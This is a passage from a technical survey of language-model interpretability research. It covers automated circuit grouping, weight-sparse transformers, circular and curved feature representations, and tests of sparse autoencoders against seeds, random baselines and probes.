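Anyone who argues that language models need learned features because circuits of neurons are huge therefore has to repeat the comparison with the right activations. But a small circuit of neurons can still be hard to interpret. One of the most important neurons for verb agreement, number 11,158 in layer 30, responds positively to the English "it" and negatively to various Russian nouns and pronouns. A researcher might well prefer a feature with one clear meaning, even if circuits of features and circuits of neurons were the same size.

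### Describing a circuit without choosing neurons by hand

Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. It has even more connections. For verb agreement, they needed around 100,000 connections among the top 1,000 neurons to reach a faithfulness of over 80 percent. Picking 23 neurons out of 257 makes the Dallas circuit readable, but the researchers already knew which six groups to look for, and they did not describe the other 234 neurons.

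General descriptions of neurons can also miss what a neuron does in a particular circuit. When Llama adds two numbers, one pole of neuron 10,436 in layer 28 contributes almost exclusively when the answer ends in 7. Its automatic description is about years ending in 7 in texts on US presidents and history. This is a useful hint for someone who already knows the neuron's role in addition, but few people would guess that role from the description.

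Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automated both the grouping and the description. For each neuron they calculate two lists. The first shows how much of the neuron's activation comes from each word of the question, and the second how much the neuron adds to the score of each likely answer. Two neurons belong together if both lists are similar. The similarity of each pair of lists is a cosine, with negative values set to zero, and the two cosines are combined by the harmonic mean:

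similarity = 2 × input × output / (input + output)

If two neurons respond to the same words (0.9) but have quite different effects on the answers (0.1), their combined similarity score is 0.18, while an ordinary average would be 0.5. If their effects are opposite, the combined score is 0, which keeps neurons that promote Austin apart from neurons that suppress it.

A language model then describes each group, and a second model uses only the description to predict the numbers in the lists. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real numbers. On the hand-made groups from the Dallas circuit, descriptions by an expert and by the language model scored about the same for inputs (0.78 and 0.77). For outputs, the language model's descriptions scored higher (0.81 against 0.65). The language model had an advantage because the researchers kept the best of its 20 attempts.

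Applied to all the questions about capitals, the method sorted the neurons into 64 groups, a number that the researchers set by hand. They then switched off one group at a time. On the Dallas question the model normally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5 percent:

| Group switched off | Most likely answers |
|---|---|
| Capital city first token | Texas 93.4%, Oklahoma 3.2% |
| Dallas Texas | Austin 52.7%, Oklahoma 22.1%, Atlanta 11.8% |
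| Not southern capitals | Austin 98.4%, Texas 1.2% |
| Iowa Cedar Rapids | Austin 96.1%, Texas 1.8% |

The first two rows agree with the hand-made circuit. Without the neurons for capital cities, the model stops at Texas, and without those for Dallas and Texas, it often moves to another state. The third group normally suppresses "Austin" slightly, and the fourth is irrelevant, as its label suggests.

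But the method put Dallas and Texas in the same group, which hides the step between them that made the circuit interesting. This follows from how the method measures similarity. A Dallas neuron and a Texas neuron both get their activation from the word "Dallas", and both end up promoting "Austin". To separate them, the method would also have to use their layers or the connection between them.

A group's label is not always a reliable guide to its effect. On the question whose correct answer is Atlanta, the model seems to get stuck at the intermediate step. After most of the ablations, it gave "Georgia" a probability of over 60 percent and "Atlanta" about a third. Switching off a group labelled "state name bias" made "Atlanta" the top answer, as expected. Switching off a group labelled as suppressing direct capital answers should also have helped, but "Atlanta" fell to 15.9 percent. According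 to its longer description, this group also suppresses state names, so switching it off probably helped "Georgia" more.

### Training a model with fewer connections

All these methods try to simplify the circuits of a finished model. At OpenAI in 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues tried to train models whose circuits are simple from the start (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each part of the model and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept, from all the weights to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. With so few connections, a neuron can't easily spread a concept over many others.

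The positions in an ordinary transformer's residual stream are arbitrary. In a weight-sparse model, however, rotating the stream would make most of the zero weights nonzero, so individual positions can represent concepts, just as neurons can.

The models were small and were trained only on Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they replaced every other part of the model with its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Ablating them severely damaged performance on the tasks.

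One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections and works in two steps:

1. The first MLP block writes two signals to the residual stream. One is positive at any opening quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. Much later, an attention block uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where it promotes the matching closing mark.

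A circuit for closing nested lists allowed a more demanding test. The model detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the text so far, and closes a list with two brackets if the average is high enough. If this is right, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model leave out the second closing bracket, and a stray bracket in an earlier comment should make it add an extra one. Both mistakes happened, and the first occurred in the complete model as well as in the isolated circuit. The tests on the Dallas circuit changed the model's activations and checked the answer, whereas the explanation of the bracket circuit predicted mistakes on ordinary inputs that the researchers had not yet tried.

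The method takes far too much computing power to use on leading models, because weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as ordinary ones of similar ability. As a partial remedy, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to use a single mark where a double one belonged. A second edit, to the signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

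Even with so few weights, the circuits for harder tasks spread some concepts over several nodes that also do other things. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may be useful to a model, or that their models, which are thousands of units wide, may need to be as wide as sparse autoencoders with millions of features.

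## Days of the week: concepts arranged in a circle

The circuits for Dallas and for verb agreement treat each concept as something that is more or less present, which a single direction can measure. This works for Texas but less well for the days of the week, because much of what matters about a day is which days come before and after it, and the sequence repeats.

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) found that language models place the days of the week around a circle in calendar order, and that moving a day to another point on the circle changes the models' answers. Researchers had already found circles in small networks trained only on arithmetic, but as far as Engels and colleagues knew, nobody had shown that a language model uses one to represent a concept. Later work has confirmed the circles, but has cast doubt on the ideas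 that models do calendar arithmetic by rotation and that the gaps between the days are meaningful.

### Seven points on a circle

Divide a circle of radius 1 into seven equal steps of 360/7 degrees, or about 51.4, and put Sunday at angle 0. Each day's coordinates are the cosine and sine of its angle:

| Day | Angle | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday | 0° | (1, 0) |
| Monday | 51.4° | (0.623, 0.782) |
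| Tuesday | 102.9° | (−0.223, 0.975) |
| Wednesday | 154.3° | (−0.901, 0.434) |
| Thursday | 205.7° | (−0.901, −0.434) |
| Friday | 257.1° | (−0.223, −0.975) |
| Saturday | 308.6° | (0.623, −0.782) |

Adding three days means rotating by three steps, or 154.3 degrees. A rotation by an angle θ moves the point (*x*, *y*) to

(*x* cos θ − *y* sin θ, *x* sin θ + *y* cos θ)

For 154.3 degrees the cosine is −0.901 and the sine is 0.434. Starting from Monday, this gives

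0.623 × (−0.901) − 0.782 × 0.434 = −0.901

0.623 × 0.434 + 0.782 × (−0.901) = −0.434

which is Thursday. The same rotation takes Saturday to Tuesday, so no extra rule is necessary for starting a new week.

A single direction can't represent the cyclic order of the days. The horizontal coordinate, for example, is the same for Monday and Saturday. A tilted direction can give every day a different value, but the values rise over one part of the week and fall over the rest, so they don't match the order of the days. If the days were arranged along a line from Sunday to Saturday, those two neighbouring days would be at opposite ends.

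The days keep their sequence around the circle whatever order the neurons are listed in. Suppose the two coordinates are the activations of two neurons. If the neurons swap places, Monday becomes (0.782, 0.623) and Tuesday becomes (0.975, −0.223), but the distance between them is still 0.87. All the other distances also stay the same, so Tuesday is still between Monday and Wednesday. In a real model, the circle usually lies at an angle to the neurons' axes, so each coordinate is a weighted sum of many neurons' activations.

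### Finding the circles

Engels and colleagues looked for circles without using labels, starting from sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B. They reasoned that if a model represents something as a circle, an autoencoder will tend to learn many features pointing to different parts of it, because that keeps the number of active features low. Features for neighbouring parts will have similar directions.

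They therefore grouped features by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activation vectors using only one group at a time, and plotted the results. In GPT-2, one group produced a circle for the days of the week, another for the months and a third for the years of the twentieth century. Mistral had circles for days and months. The points also varied in how strongly the group was active, so the shape was closer to a cone than a flat circle.

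Any two directions form a plane, so Engels and colleagues needed a test for whether a pattern can be split into simpler parts. They call a pattern reducible if it can be split into two independent quantities, as might be possible with latitude and longitude, or into parts that are never active together, such as separate features for different breeds of dog. A circle can't be split in either way. Its coordinates aren't independent, because knowing one narrows the other to two possible values. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th on a score that combined the tests. Engels and colleagues had already spotted the circles by eye, though, and were unsure why they hadn't found more shapes they could interpret.

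Karkada and colleagues give the same kind of explanation for the circle as for maps: how often two months appear together in text depends only on the interval between them. They proved that this symmetry produces a circle in simple word vectors. The circle remained when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months, probably because months also appear with other words, such as those for seasons. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the proof to other symmetries and uses it to explain why large language models arrange celestial objects on a sphere.

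### Moving a day around the circle

If word statistics are enough to produce a circle, finding one doesn't show that the model uses it. To test this, Engels and colleagues gave three models questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". They used every combination of a day with one to seven days, and of a month with one to twelve months:

| Model | Weekdays correct | Months correct |
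|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 did about as well as guessing, although it has both circles.

For the other two models, Engels and colleagues trained a probe to read a day's two coordinates from the residual stream at the day's token. They then replaced, for example, Monday's coordinates with Friday's, and set everything else in the vector to its average over all the questions. This pushed the answer towards the correct one for Friday. In the early layers, it worked almost as well as replacing the entire vector with one from a question about Friday. In Mistral, the replacement had little effect after about layer 17, because attention had already copied the day to the end of the question.

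They also tried points that no day occupies, at 100 angles and at distances from the centre ranging from zero to twice the normal radius. Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle, as one would expect if the angle represents the day.

The autoencoder's circle worked nearly as well as the probe's in layer 8, even though the autoencoder was trained only on general text and the probe was trained on the calendar questions themselves. In layer 6, the autoencoder's circle worked far better than the probe trained on layer 8, which had almost no effect there. The probe might have fit a pattern specific to those questions, but the autoencoder's results are good evidence that the circle is part of the model.

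### Base-10 addition instead of rotation

These experiments changed which day the model started from, but did not show how it adds the two days. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B uses ordinary addition, not rotation around the week or the year. When asked for the month six months after August, the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February.

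Feucht and colleagues traced this addition to the MLP block in layer 18. They found a small part of the residual stream that carries the result and copied its contents from one prompt to another. Copying from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February". Copying from a question about months into an addition prompt made the model give the months question's sum in over 60 percent of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14. Questions whose sums were 3 and 15 gave different numbers, though the answer to both is March, so the model had not yet reduced the sum to a number from 1 to 12.

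A circle for the answer appeared reliably only in layers 22 to 25, after the addition. The model's mistakes also fit this account. Most came from questions that go past the end of the cycle, such as two months after December. A rotation would handle these as easily as any other question.

The addition does use circles, but with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 instead of 7 or 12. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in layer 18 that write to these circles, about 0.2 percent of the neurons in that layer. Setting them to zero cut the model's accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 percent. Setting all the layer's other neurons to zero instead cut accuracy only to 86 percent.

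Each neuron belongs to a group with one period. Within a group, the neurons' contributions add up to a vector whose angle gives the sum's position within that period. For four hours after 18:00, the sum is 22, which is 2 past a multiple of 10, so on the circle with period 10 it is at 2/10 of a full turn, or 72 degrees. The number 12 is at the same angle, but on the circle with period 20, 22 is at 36 degrees and 12 is on the opposite side, at 216 degrees. Reading the sum therefore requires combining several neurons to find the angle on each circle, and then combining the circles.

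This doesn't contradict the earlier intervention results, since the model still has to identify the starting day before adding. But we can't conclude that the model computes with a circular representation just because it has one and there is an easy way to compute with it. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only questions that count forwards, and they did not determine how the model turns 14 into February.

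### Between Monday and Tuesday

On a continuous circle, a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday should mean something, perhaps midnight. Engels and colleagues found some evidence for this in Mistral, where "very early on Monday" was slightly closer to Sunday than "very late on Monday" was.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, fitted a smooth closed curve through the average activation vectors for the seven days. Papers on the subject call such a curve or surface a manifold. When they steered Llama 3.1 8B along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the model's most likely answer changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. When they steered in a straight line, the probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any day. The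 worked example suggests a reason, since the midpoint between Monday and Thursday, (−0.139, 0.174), is only 0.22 from the centre, where there are no days.

Distances along the curve also matched the differences between the model's outputs more closely than straight-line distances did. The correlations were 0.99 and 0.89 for weekdays, and 0.89 and 0.53 for months. So the curve's shape matters for steering. But the researchers drew the parts of the curve between the days themselves, so whether those parts represent anything is a separate question.

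*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) concludes that they don't. Wurgaft and colleagues had steered in layer 28 of 32, close to the output. When Gupta and colleagues steered in layer 2, the output changed in steps, little near each day and quickly between days.

They then looked for a concept that the model might represent with positions between the days on the circle. Clock times shifted a day's position by at most 6.3 degrees, about as much as phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. They also gave the model sentences that end just before a time, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving "Wednesday" halfway to the next day changed the predicted time by about a minute. An equally large change along a direction outside the circle's plane, taken from the difference between late and early times, shifted the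 predicted time by one to two hours, so the model does represent the time of day, but outside that plane.

Sentences that left doubt between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", didn't fill the gap between those days either. Less certainty moved the activations towards the centre of the circle, but they stayed close to the line from the centre to one of the two days. In excerpts from the web, the activations formed seven separate clusters after Gupta and colleagues removed the shift that the preceding text caused for all seven days alike.

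The experiment with the train is the most convincing of these, because it directly tests what the model uses. The steps are harder to interpret, because they depend partly on the scores of the weekday names and nobody fully understands why models are less sensitive to changes in some regions than in others. Weekdays are also an easy case for the discrete view, because there are only seven of them.

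### Counting characters along a curve

A number that can take many values is a better test of continuity. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks its position in a line of text. Many documents limit lines to a fixed width, such as 50 characters. To predict the line break, the model has to estimate how many characters the line already has and whether the next word fits. It receives only tokens, whose lengths aren't marked.

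Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream in layer 2 for every character count from 1 to 150, and the averages formed a twisting curve. Six dimensions captured 95 percent of their variation. A linear probe can still predict the count, with an R² of 0.985 after layer 1, even though the curve is far from straight. The probe's accuracy therefore does not show that the model represents the count along a single direction.

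Together, ten features in a large dictionary cover the curve. Each is active over a range of character counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider as the count rises. Usually two features are active at a time, and their relative strengths show where the count lies between them.

Two interventions showed that the model uses this part of the residual stream. Removing it made the model much worse at predicting line breaks but had little effect on other tokens. The second intervention used a line of 42 characters where the next word, "aluminum", was too long to fit. Replacing the average vector for 42 with the one for another count changed whether the model predicted a line break, even when the replacement changed only the six dimensions.

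The curve is useful because attention can rotate it. The model has a similar curve for the width of earlier lines. In the residual stream, the two curves point in fairly different directions, with cosine similarities of at most about 0.25. Some attention heads (the separate units in an attention block) rotate them so that each character count lines up almost perfectly with a slightly larger line width. These heads respond most strongly when the line is nearly full. For example, suppose each character adds 2 degrees, so a count of 42 is at 84 degrees and a width of 47 is at 94. A head that rotates the count by 10 degrees makes the two line up exactly when five characters are left, and the same head works for every line width. If the count and the width were each a single number along a direction, multiplying them would just give a larger result for longer lines.

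One such head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model combines several heads with different offsets. Later, it represents the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word in directions nearly at right angles. A flat boundary can then separate words that fit from words that don't.

Gurnee and colleagues used this account to predict a mistake the model would make. Some of the heads that count characters also respond to "@@", which marks a position in records of changes to code. Inserting "@@" into ordinary text drew these heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the model's prediction. Most of the other 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and the most disruptive were mainly pairs used in code.

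*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* followed a small transformer as it learned the same task. The model's counting curve emerged at the same time as it began to predict line breaks accurately. Before that, removing the corresponding part of the activations did not hurt the model's performance.

### What a sparse autoencoder does with a curve

The ten position features are a fairly typical result of training a sparse autoencoder on a curve, and the circle of weekdays shows why. Suppose a dictionary has four features for the circle, pointing right, left, up and down. (Activations can't be negative, so "right" can't also stand for "left".) Rebuilding Monday takes 0.623 of "right" and 0.782 of "up", a total activation of 1.405. With one feature per day, it takes only the Monday feature, at strength 1. The second dictionary has a lower sparsity penalty, so training favours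 it if there is room for the extra features.

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained autoencoders on points from around a circle. The loss kept falling slightly as they added more features, each covering a shorter arc. This could be a problem, because a large autoencoder might use up its features on common curves and miss rarer concepts. In one of their simulations, an autoencoder with 100 million features found only 3 million different concepts. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, extra features soon stopped helping. The cone-shaped patterns in GPT-2 vary in this way, so the problem may be smaller in real models, though Michaud and colleagues could not settle the question.

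Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three outcomes:

- **Capture:** a small, fixed group of features rebuilds the whole shape, with about as many features as the shape needs dimensions.
- **Shattering:** each feature covers its own part of the shape, and features for different parts are rarely active together.
- **Dilution:** many overlapping features cover the shape, and no small group is enough to rebuild it.

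Capture is provably possible if the reconstruction is accurate and the features' directions don't overlap too much. In artificial data with 48 known shapes, capture worked best with about four active features per input, and allowing more led to dilution.

Tests of five kinds of sparse autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B mostly showed dilution. The tests covered concepts such as temperature, colour and the days of the week. When the most useful features for each concept were added one at a time, the reconstruction kept improving well after the number of features exceeded the number of dimensions that the shape needs. Individual features still responded selectively to particular days. Among the features for calendar years, some were active on years with the same last digit, and others responded to the decade.

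This helps explain why steering with one feature can go wrong. If the activations represent Monday and a researcher adds the Tuesday feature at strength 1, the result is (0.400, 1.757), which lies in a direction halfway between the two days and is 80 percent further from the centre than either. To get to Tuesday, the researcher would also have to remove the Monday feature.

It also makes the features harder to group. Engels and colleagues found their circles by comparing directions, but features that cover different parts of a shape may not have similar directions. In a small test by Bhalla and colleagues, with nine features for colours, days and temperature, cosine similarity failed to sort the features by concept. It worked better to look at which features tended to be active together or apart, after allowing for how often each was active overall. Applied to a whole dictionary, this approach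 also found a shape that nobody had been looking for, which represented the degree of measurement error in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still consider the approach a workaround, because many features respond to a mixture of things. Their employer, Goodfire, has since proposed a new method meant to recover such shapes whole.

### Whether ordinary features are enough

A dictionary can split a shape across several features and still preserve it. In the line-position study, the ten features together closely reconstructed the curve for all 150 character counts, with slight kinks near each feature's direction. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the features and the curve are two descriptions of the same thing, and that the features describe the character count completely, except for the reconstruction error.

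They also used the features to find the curve. They had first tried using only probes and interventions, but made no progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities. For example, they didn't know that the model represents the line width separately and only at line breaks. Fitting a curve directly requires a known variable, which is easy to find for character counts but much harder for most concepts.

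Separate features may even be the more accurate description of the days of the week. If Gupta and colleagues are right that the model uses seven states with nothing meaningful in between, a dictionary with one feature per day has a feature for each state. The angles between the features still show the order of the days, though a researcher who read only the seven labels would miss it. In the worked example, neighbouring days have a cosine similarity of 0.62, and days three steps apart have one of −0.90.

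The case for the curve is stronger with character counts. Gurnee and colleagues say that a description in terms of features alone carries a "complexity tax", meaning that it can be true but needlessly complicated. An attention head applies a single rotation to the counting curve. In terms of features, the same operation is a table of weights linking every feature for the current position to every feature for the line width, and the rotation is hard to see in that table unless one already knows that the features lie along a curve.

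## Dictionaries tested against new seeds, random baselines and probes

Gurnee and colleagues could check their ten position features by counting the characters in a line. Most features in a dictionary have no known correct value to check against. A feature that seems to represent beer bottles might be part of how the model works, or it might reflect just one of many ways a sparse autoencoder could have divided up the same activations. To find out, researchers have retrained dictionaries from scratch, replaced parts of them with random numbers, and compared them with simpler methods on practical tasks.

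### Matching the features of two runs

A sparse autoencoder starts training from random weights set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features on the output of an MLP block in Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the seed.

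Features have no natural order, any more than neurons do, so Paulo and Belrose had to match them between the runs. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. Here is an invented example with three features in each run:

| | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Feature 2 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
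| Feature 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Features 1 and 2 are both closest to B, but only one can be paired with it. Pairing 1 with B, 2 with A and 3 with C gives a total similarity of 2.15. The next best option swaps A and B and totals 1.90. Feature 2 is therefore paired with A, but their similarity is only 0.30, so feature 2 has no real counterpart. This could happen if the first run split a feature that the second run kept whole.

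Paulo and Belrose did the pairing twice, once with the encoder's weights and once with the decoder's. They counted a feature as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. By this test, 42 percent of the features were shared. For a dictionary of about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent. The similarities formed two groups, one high and one low, so the result doesn't depend much on the cut-off. Letting several features have the same partner barely changed it.

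With seven more seeds, for nine in total, about 35 percent of the features in a typical run still had no match in any other run. Some of these were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the feature paired with it in another run, with a similarity of 0.10, responded to something unrelated. On average, though, features that appeared in more runs were easier to interpret.

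An unmatched feature may therefore be a real pattern that the other runs missed or divided differently, rather than an artefact. But a single run can't provide a complete list of a model's features, which some researchers had hoped to use to verify, for example, that the model will never lie. A dictionary with no feature for lying is only weak evidence of that, because a run with another seed might produce one.

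The overlap fell with larger dictionaries and more active features per token, and rose with longer training. ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty shared more features across seeds than TopK ones, even at the same sparsity. This may be why earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller ReLU dictionaries, found that over 90 percent of features were shared. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every dictionary in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, which may partly explain any similarity between features in neighbouring layers of Gemma.

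### Replacing the encoder with a search

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, suspect that the encoder causes some of the inconsistency. It has to estimate all the feature activations in a single pass, and we saw with concepts A and B that the estimates can be far off when features overlap. These errors also affect how the directions change during training.

Their method, ConSDL, has no encoder. For each activation vector *x*, it searches in small steps for the non-negative feature activations *f* that minimise

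½‖*x* − *W*dec *f* − *b*dec‖² + λ (*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

It then takes the features that came out above zero and recalculates their strengths without the penalty, which corrects the shrinkage. It updates the directions only after this step. Another penalty discourages features that are active on the same input from pointing in nearly the same direction.

Choi and colleagues tested this on two image models and two language models, with three seeds for each setting. The directions of matched features had an average similarity of 0.84, and their activations had an average correlation of 0.78. These figures are 17.6 and 35.9 percent above the average of six autoencoder designs, but only 1.9 and 13.3 percent above the best of the six on each measure, so the improvement is mostly in the correlation of activations.

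A high consistency score can also be misleading. On the image model CLIP, a version of ConSDL without the additional penalty learned directions that were more similar across seeds than the full method's (0.85 against 0.78). But 5,564 of the 12,288 features in that version were near copies of others, compared with about one in the full method.

Two methods could each be perfectly consistent across seeds and still disagree with each other. A ReLU autoencoder had one feature for beer bottles, while ConSDL had five, including features for the necks of bottles, bubbles, and beer in glasses. Running more seeds can't show which description is closer to what CLIP computes. Bricken and colleagues worried that a slow search algorithm might find features that the model itself can't access, and that concern applies here too.

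The best evidence that consistency matters comes from artificial data. When Choi and colleagues built activation vectors from known features, the methods that agreed most across seeds usually also recovered the true directions best (correlation 0.90). But they built these vectors as sparse sums of directions, and real activations may not have that structure. The method also takes more computing power to train, and nobody has shown that it works on models with billions of parameters.

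### Dictionaries with random parts

Artificial data can also show whether a dictionary that rebuilds activations well has found the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues placed 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation vector from about 20 of them. They trained four kinds of autoencoder, giving each the correct number of features and the correct average number of active features per vector.

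In the more realistic version, some features were far more common than others. All four autoencoders explained about 71 percent of the variation. TopK recovered 43 percent of the true features, but the other three recovered only 7 to 9 percent, and almost all of those were the most common ones. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent. BatchTopK recovered three of the 3,200 features but still explained about 67 percent of the variation.

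These percentages are not estimates for language models. The test was very crowded, with 32 features per dimension. Choi and colleagues used 4 to 16 and found that ordinary autoencoders often did well at the lower end of that range, especially when the features were about equally common. We don't know which setting is closest to a real model. Still, the experiment shows that a dictionary can explain most of the variation and miss nearly all the features.

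There is no list of true features for real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues tested whether fully trained dictionaries scored better than ones in which only some of the parameters were trained. Most of the tests used Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries with 73,728 features.

| Version | What stays random | What still learns |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder | Every feature's direction | When each feature activates |
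| Frozen encoder | The weights that read the activations | The directions and the activation thresholds |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Most of each direction, which must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start | The rest of the direction, and when the feature activates |

The soft-frozen version came close to full training on several standard scores. It explained 79 percent of the variation, compared with 85 percent for full training. In a test where a language model used each feature's description to predict which texts would activate it, the soft-frozen version scored 0.88 and full training 0.90, with 0.5 for guessing. Another test, RAVEL, replaces, for example, some of the features for Paris with those for Tokyo. The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. The soft-frozen version scored higher on this test, with 0.78 compared with about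 0.72 to 0.74 for full training.

However, a soft-frozen feature can still learn a great deal, so it is far from random. Suppose *r* is a feature's random starting direction and *d* is a useful direction at right angles to it, both of length 1. The rule allows the feature to move to 0.8*r* + 0.6*d*, which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with *d*, far more than chance would produce in a residual stream with 2,304 dimensions. The feature's encoder is also unrestricted.

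The fully frozen versions are the better test, and they did noticeably worse on some measures. They explained only 58 and 60 percent of the variation and scored about 0.57 to 0.63 on RAVEL. With a frozen encoder, only about 30 percent of the features scored above 0.7 on the description test.

The frozen versions did nearly as well as full training at sparse probing, where the researchers picked the single best feature for a concept, such as a profession or a programming language, and used it as a classifier. At one setting, the trained dictionary and the frozen decoder both scored 0.70, and the frozen encoder scored 0.65. Among tens of thousands of features, a few will correlate with almost any concept by chance, so finding one that detects a concept moderately well is hardly any evidence that the dictionary has found the model's own concepts. Korznikov and colleagues present these results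 as a criticism of the scores, not as a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

### Dictionaries for a model that has learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the dictionary. They replaced each weight matrix in Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with random numbers of the same average and spread, then trained TopK autoencoders on the randomised models' activations. A separate language model wrote an explanation of each feature and used it to judge whether highlighted tokens in a text were the ones that activated the feature.

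Features from the random models often scored about as well as features from the trained ones, particularly for the larger models. The usual reconstruction measures were often similar too. Only a control scored close to guessing. It gave a token such as "bridge" a new random vector each time it appeared.

The control suggests an explanation. Even without training, a transformer turns "bridge" into a fairly distinctive vector wherever the word appears. An autoencoder can learn a feature for that vector, and "the word bridge" is an accurate description of it. To check this, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each feature's activation across tokens. Entropy is zero if a feature is active on only one token, and 3 bits if its activation is spread evenly over eight (log₂ 8 = 3). In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if the features became more abstract. In the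 random models, it was usually lower and did not rise in this way.

So trained and random models differ, but the explanation score doesn't reflect the difference, because simple features are the easiest to describe. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing against random models and measuring how abstract the features are. They don't claim that dictionaries of trained models contain nothing more than dictionaries of random ones.

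### Contests with probes and prompts

Beating a random dictionary is a weak test. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) asked whether dictionaries help with training classifiers on a model's activations, something people want to do anyway. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline appeared on a front page.

For each task, they trained a probe on the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. They compared it with an ordinary linear probe and four other standard classifiers, all using the original activations. To imitate a researcher who doesn't know in advance what will work, they picked the method that did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data, both with and without the dictionary probes as options. With plenty of balanced data, they picked a dictionary probe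 in 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding the dictionary probes slightly lowered the average score.

Kantamneni and colleagues found that dictionary probes brought no overall improvement when training sets had as few as two examples, when classes were very unequal, or when up to half of the training labels were flipped. Dictionaries might have been expected to help more with such poor data, since a few meaningful features leave less room for overfitting. The dictionary probes also often did worse than ordinary probes when the test texts differed from the training texts.

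In one of these failures, a feature described as "mentions of living rooms" detected the English phrase almost perfectly, with an AUC (the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one) of 0.99. On French translations the AUC fell to 0.64, because the feature was completely inactive on the French phrase. The Golden Gate Bridge feature passed a similar test in several languages, but a reader couldn't tell from the labels alone which of the two features works in French.

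*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting and steering, using 500 concepts and two Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from published labels of dictionary features, and the supervised methods had 144 examples per concept. For steering, a language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

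| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Dictionary feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Dictionary feature chosen with the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | |

Most of the gap in detection disappears when the feature is chosen using labelled examples instead of the published labels, so the published labels were a large part of the problem. The high score for counting words also suggests that many of the concepts were easy to recognise from vocabulary alone. For steering, choosing the feature better made no difference, and prompting was far ahead of everything in the table.

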